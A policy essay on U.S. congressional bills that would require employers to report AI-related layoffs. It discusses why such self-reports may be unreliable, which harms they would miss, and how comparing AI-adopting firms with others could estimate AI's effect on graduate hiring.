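Several bills in Congress would improve the evidence on how AI affects jobs. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) in June. Legislation that Representative Sara Jacobs co-introduced would require large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, according to Osmonbekov. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would improve the tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor and forecasts for occupations exposed to automation, and would provide for a study of a rapid retraining programme.

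Regular reports from employers could show which occupations and towns were losing jobs, and whether the losses were growing. That would be enough to decide where to send training money or which occupations to add to a list. The reports would be much less reliable as proof in an individual case, because the employer would be giving its own opinion of the cause.

Employers' answers also depend on who is asking. New York added a question about automation to its official mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no company answered yes. Yet American employers often blame AI when they announce layoffs publicly. Talking about AI can make a company look modern to investors, while admitting its role to a regulator may only bring trouble. If answering yes entitled laid-off workers to benefits at no cost to the company, many more employers would probably do so, including some that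 had not automated any work.

Layoff reports would miss much of the harm even if every employer were honest. A small publisher might close because a competitor used AI to sell similar books at half the price, yet truthfully report that it had never replaced anyone with AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance had a similar problem, and in 2002 Congress extended it to workers who made parts for products that had lost sales to imports. The reports also leave out graduates who can't find jobs and freelancers who lose work, because neither group is laid off.

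Congress could fill some of these gaps by asking large employers how many people they dismissed, how many entry-level people they hired and how much they spent on freelancers. Inspectors can check these figures against company accounts. Statisticians could then compare companies that adopted AI early with similar companies that didn't. If the early adopters had cut graduate hiring by 30% and the others by 10%, AI could plausibly explain about 20 percentage points of the early adopters' decline. The estimate would help Congress decide how much to spend on first jobs for graduates, without requiring any graduate to prove why an employer had turned them down.
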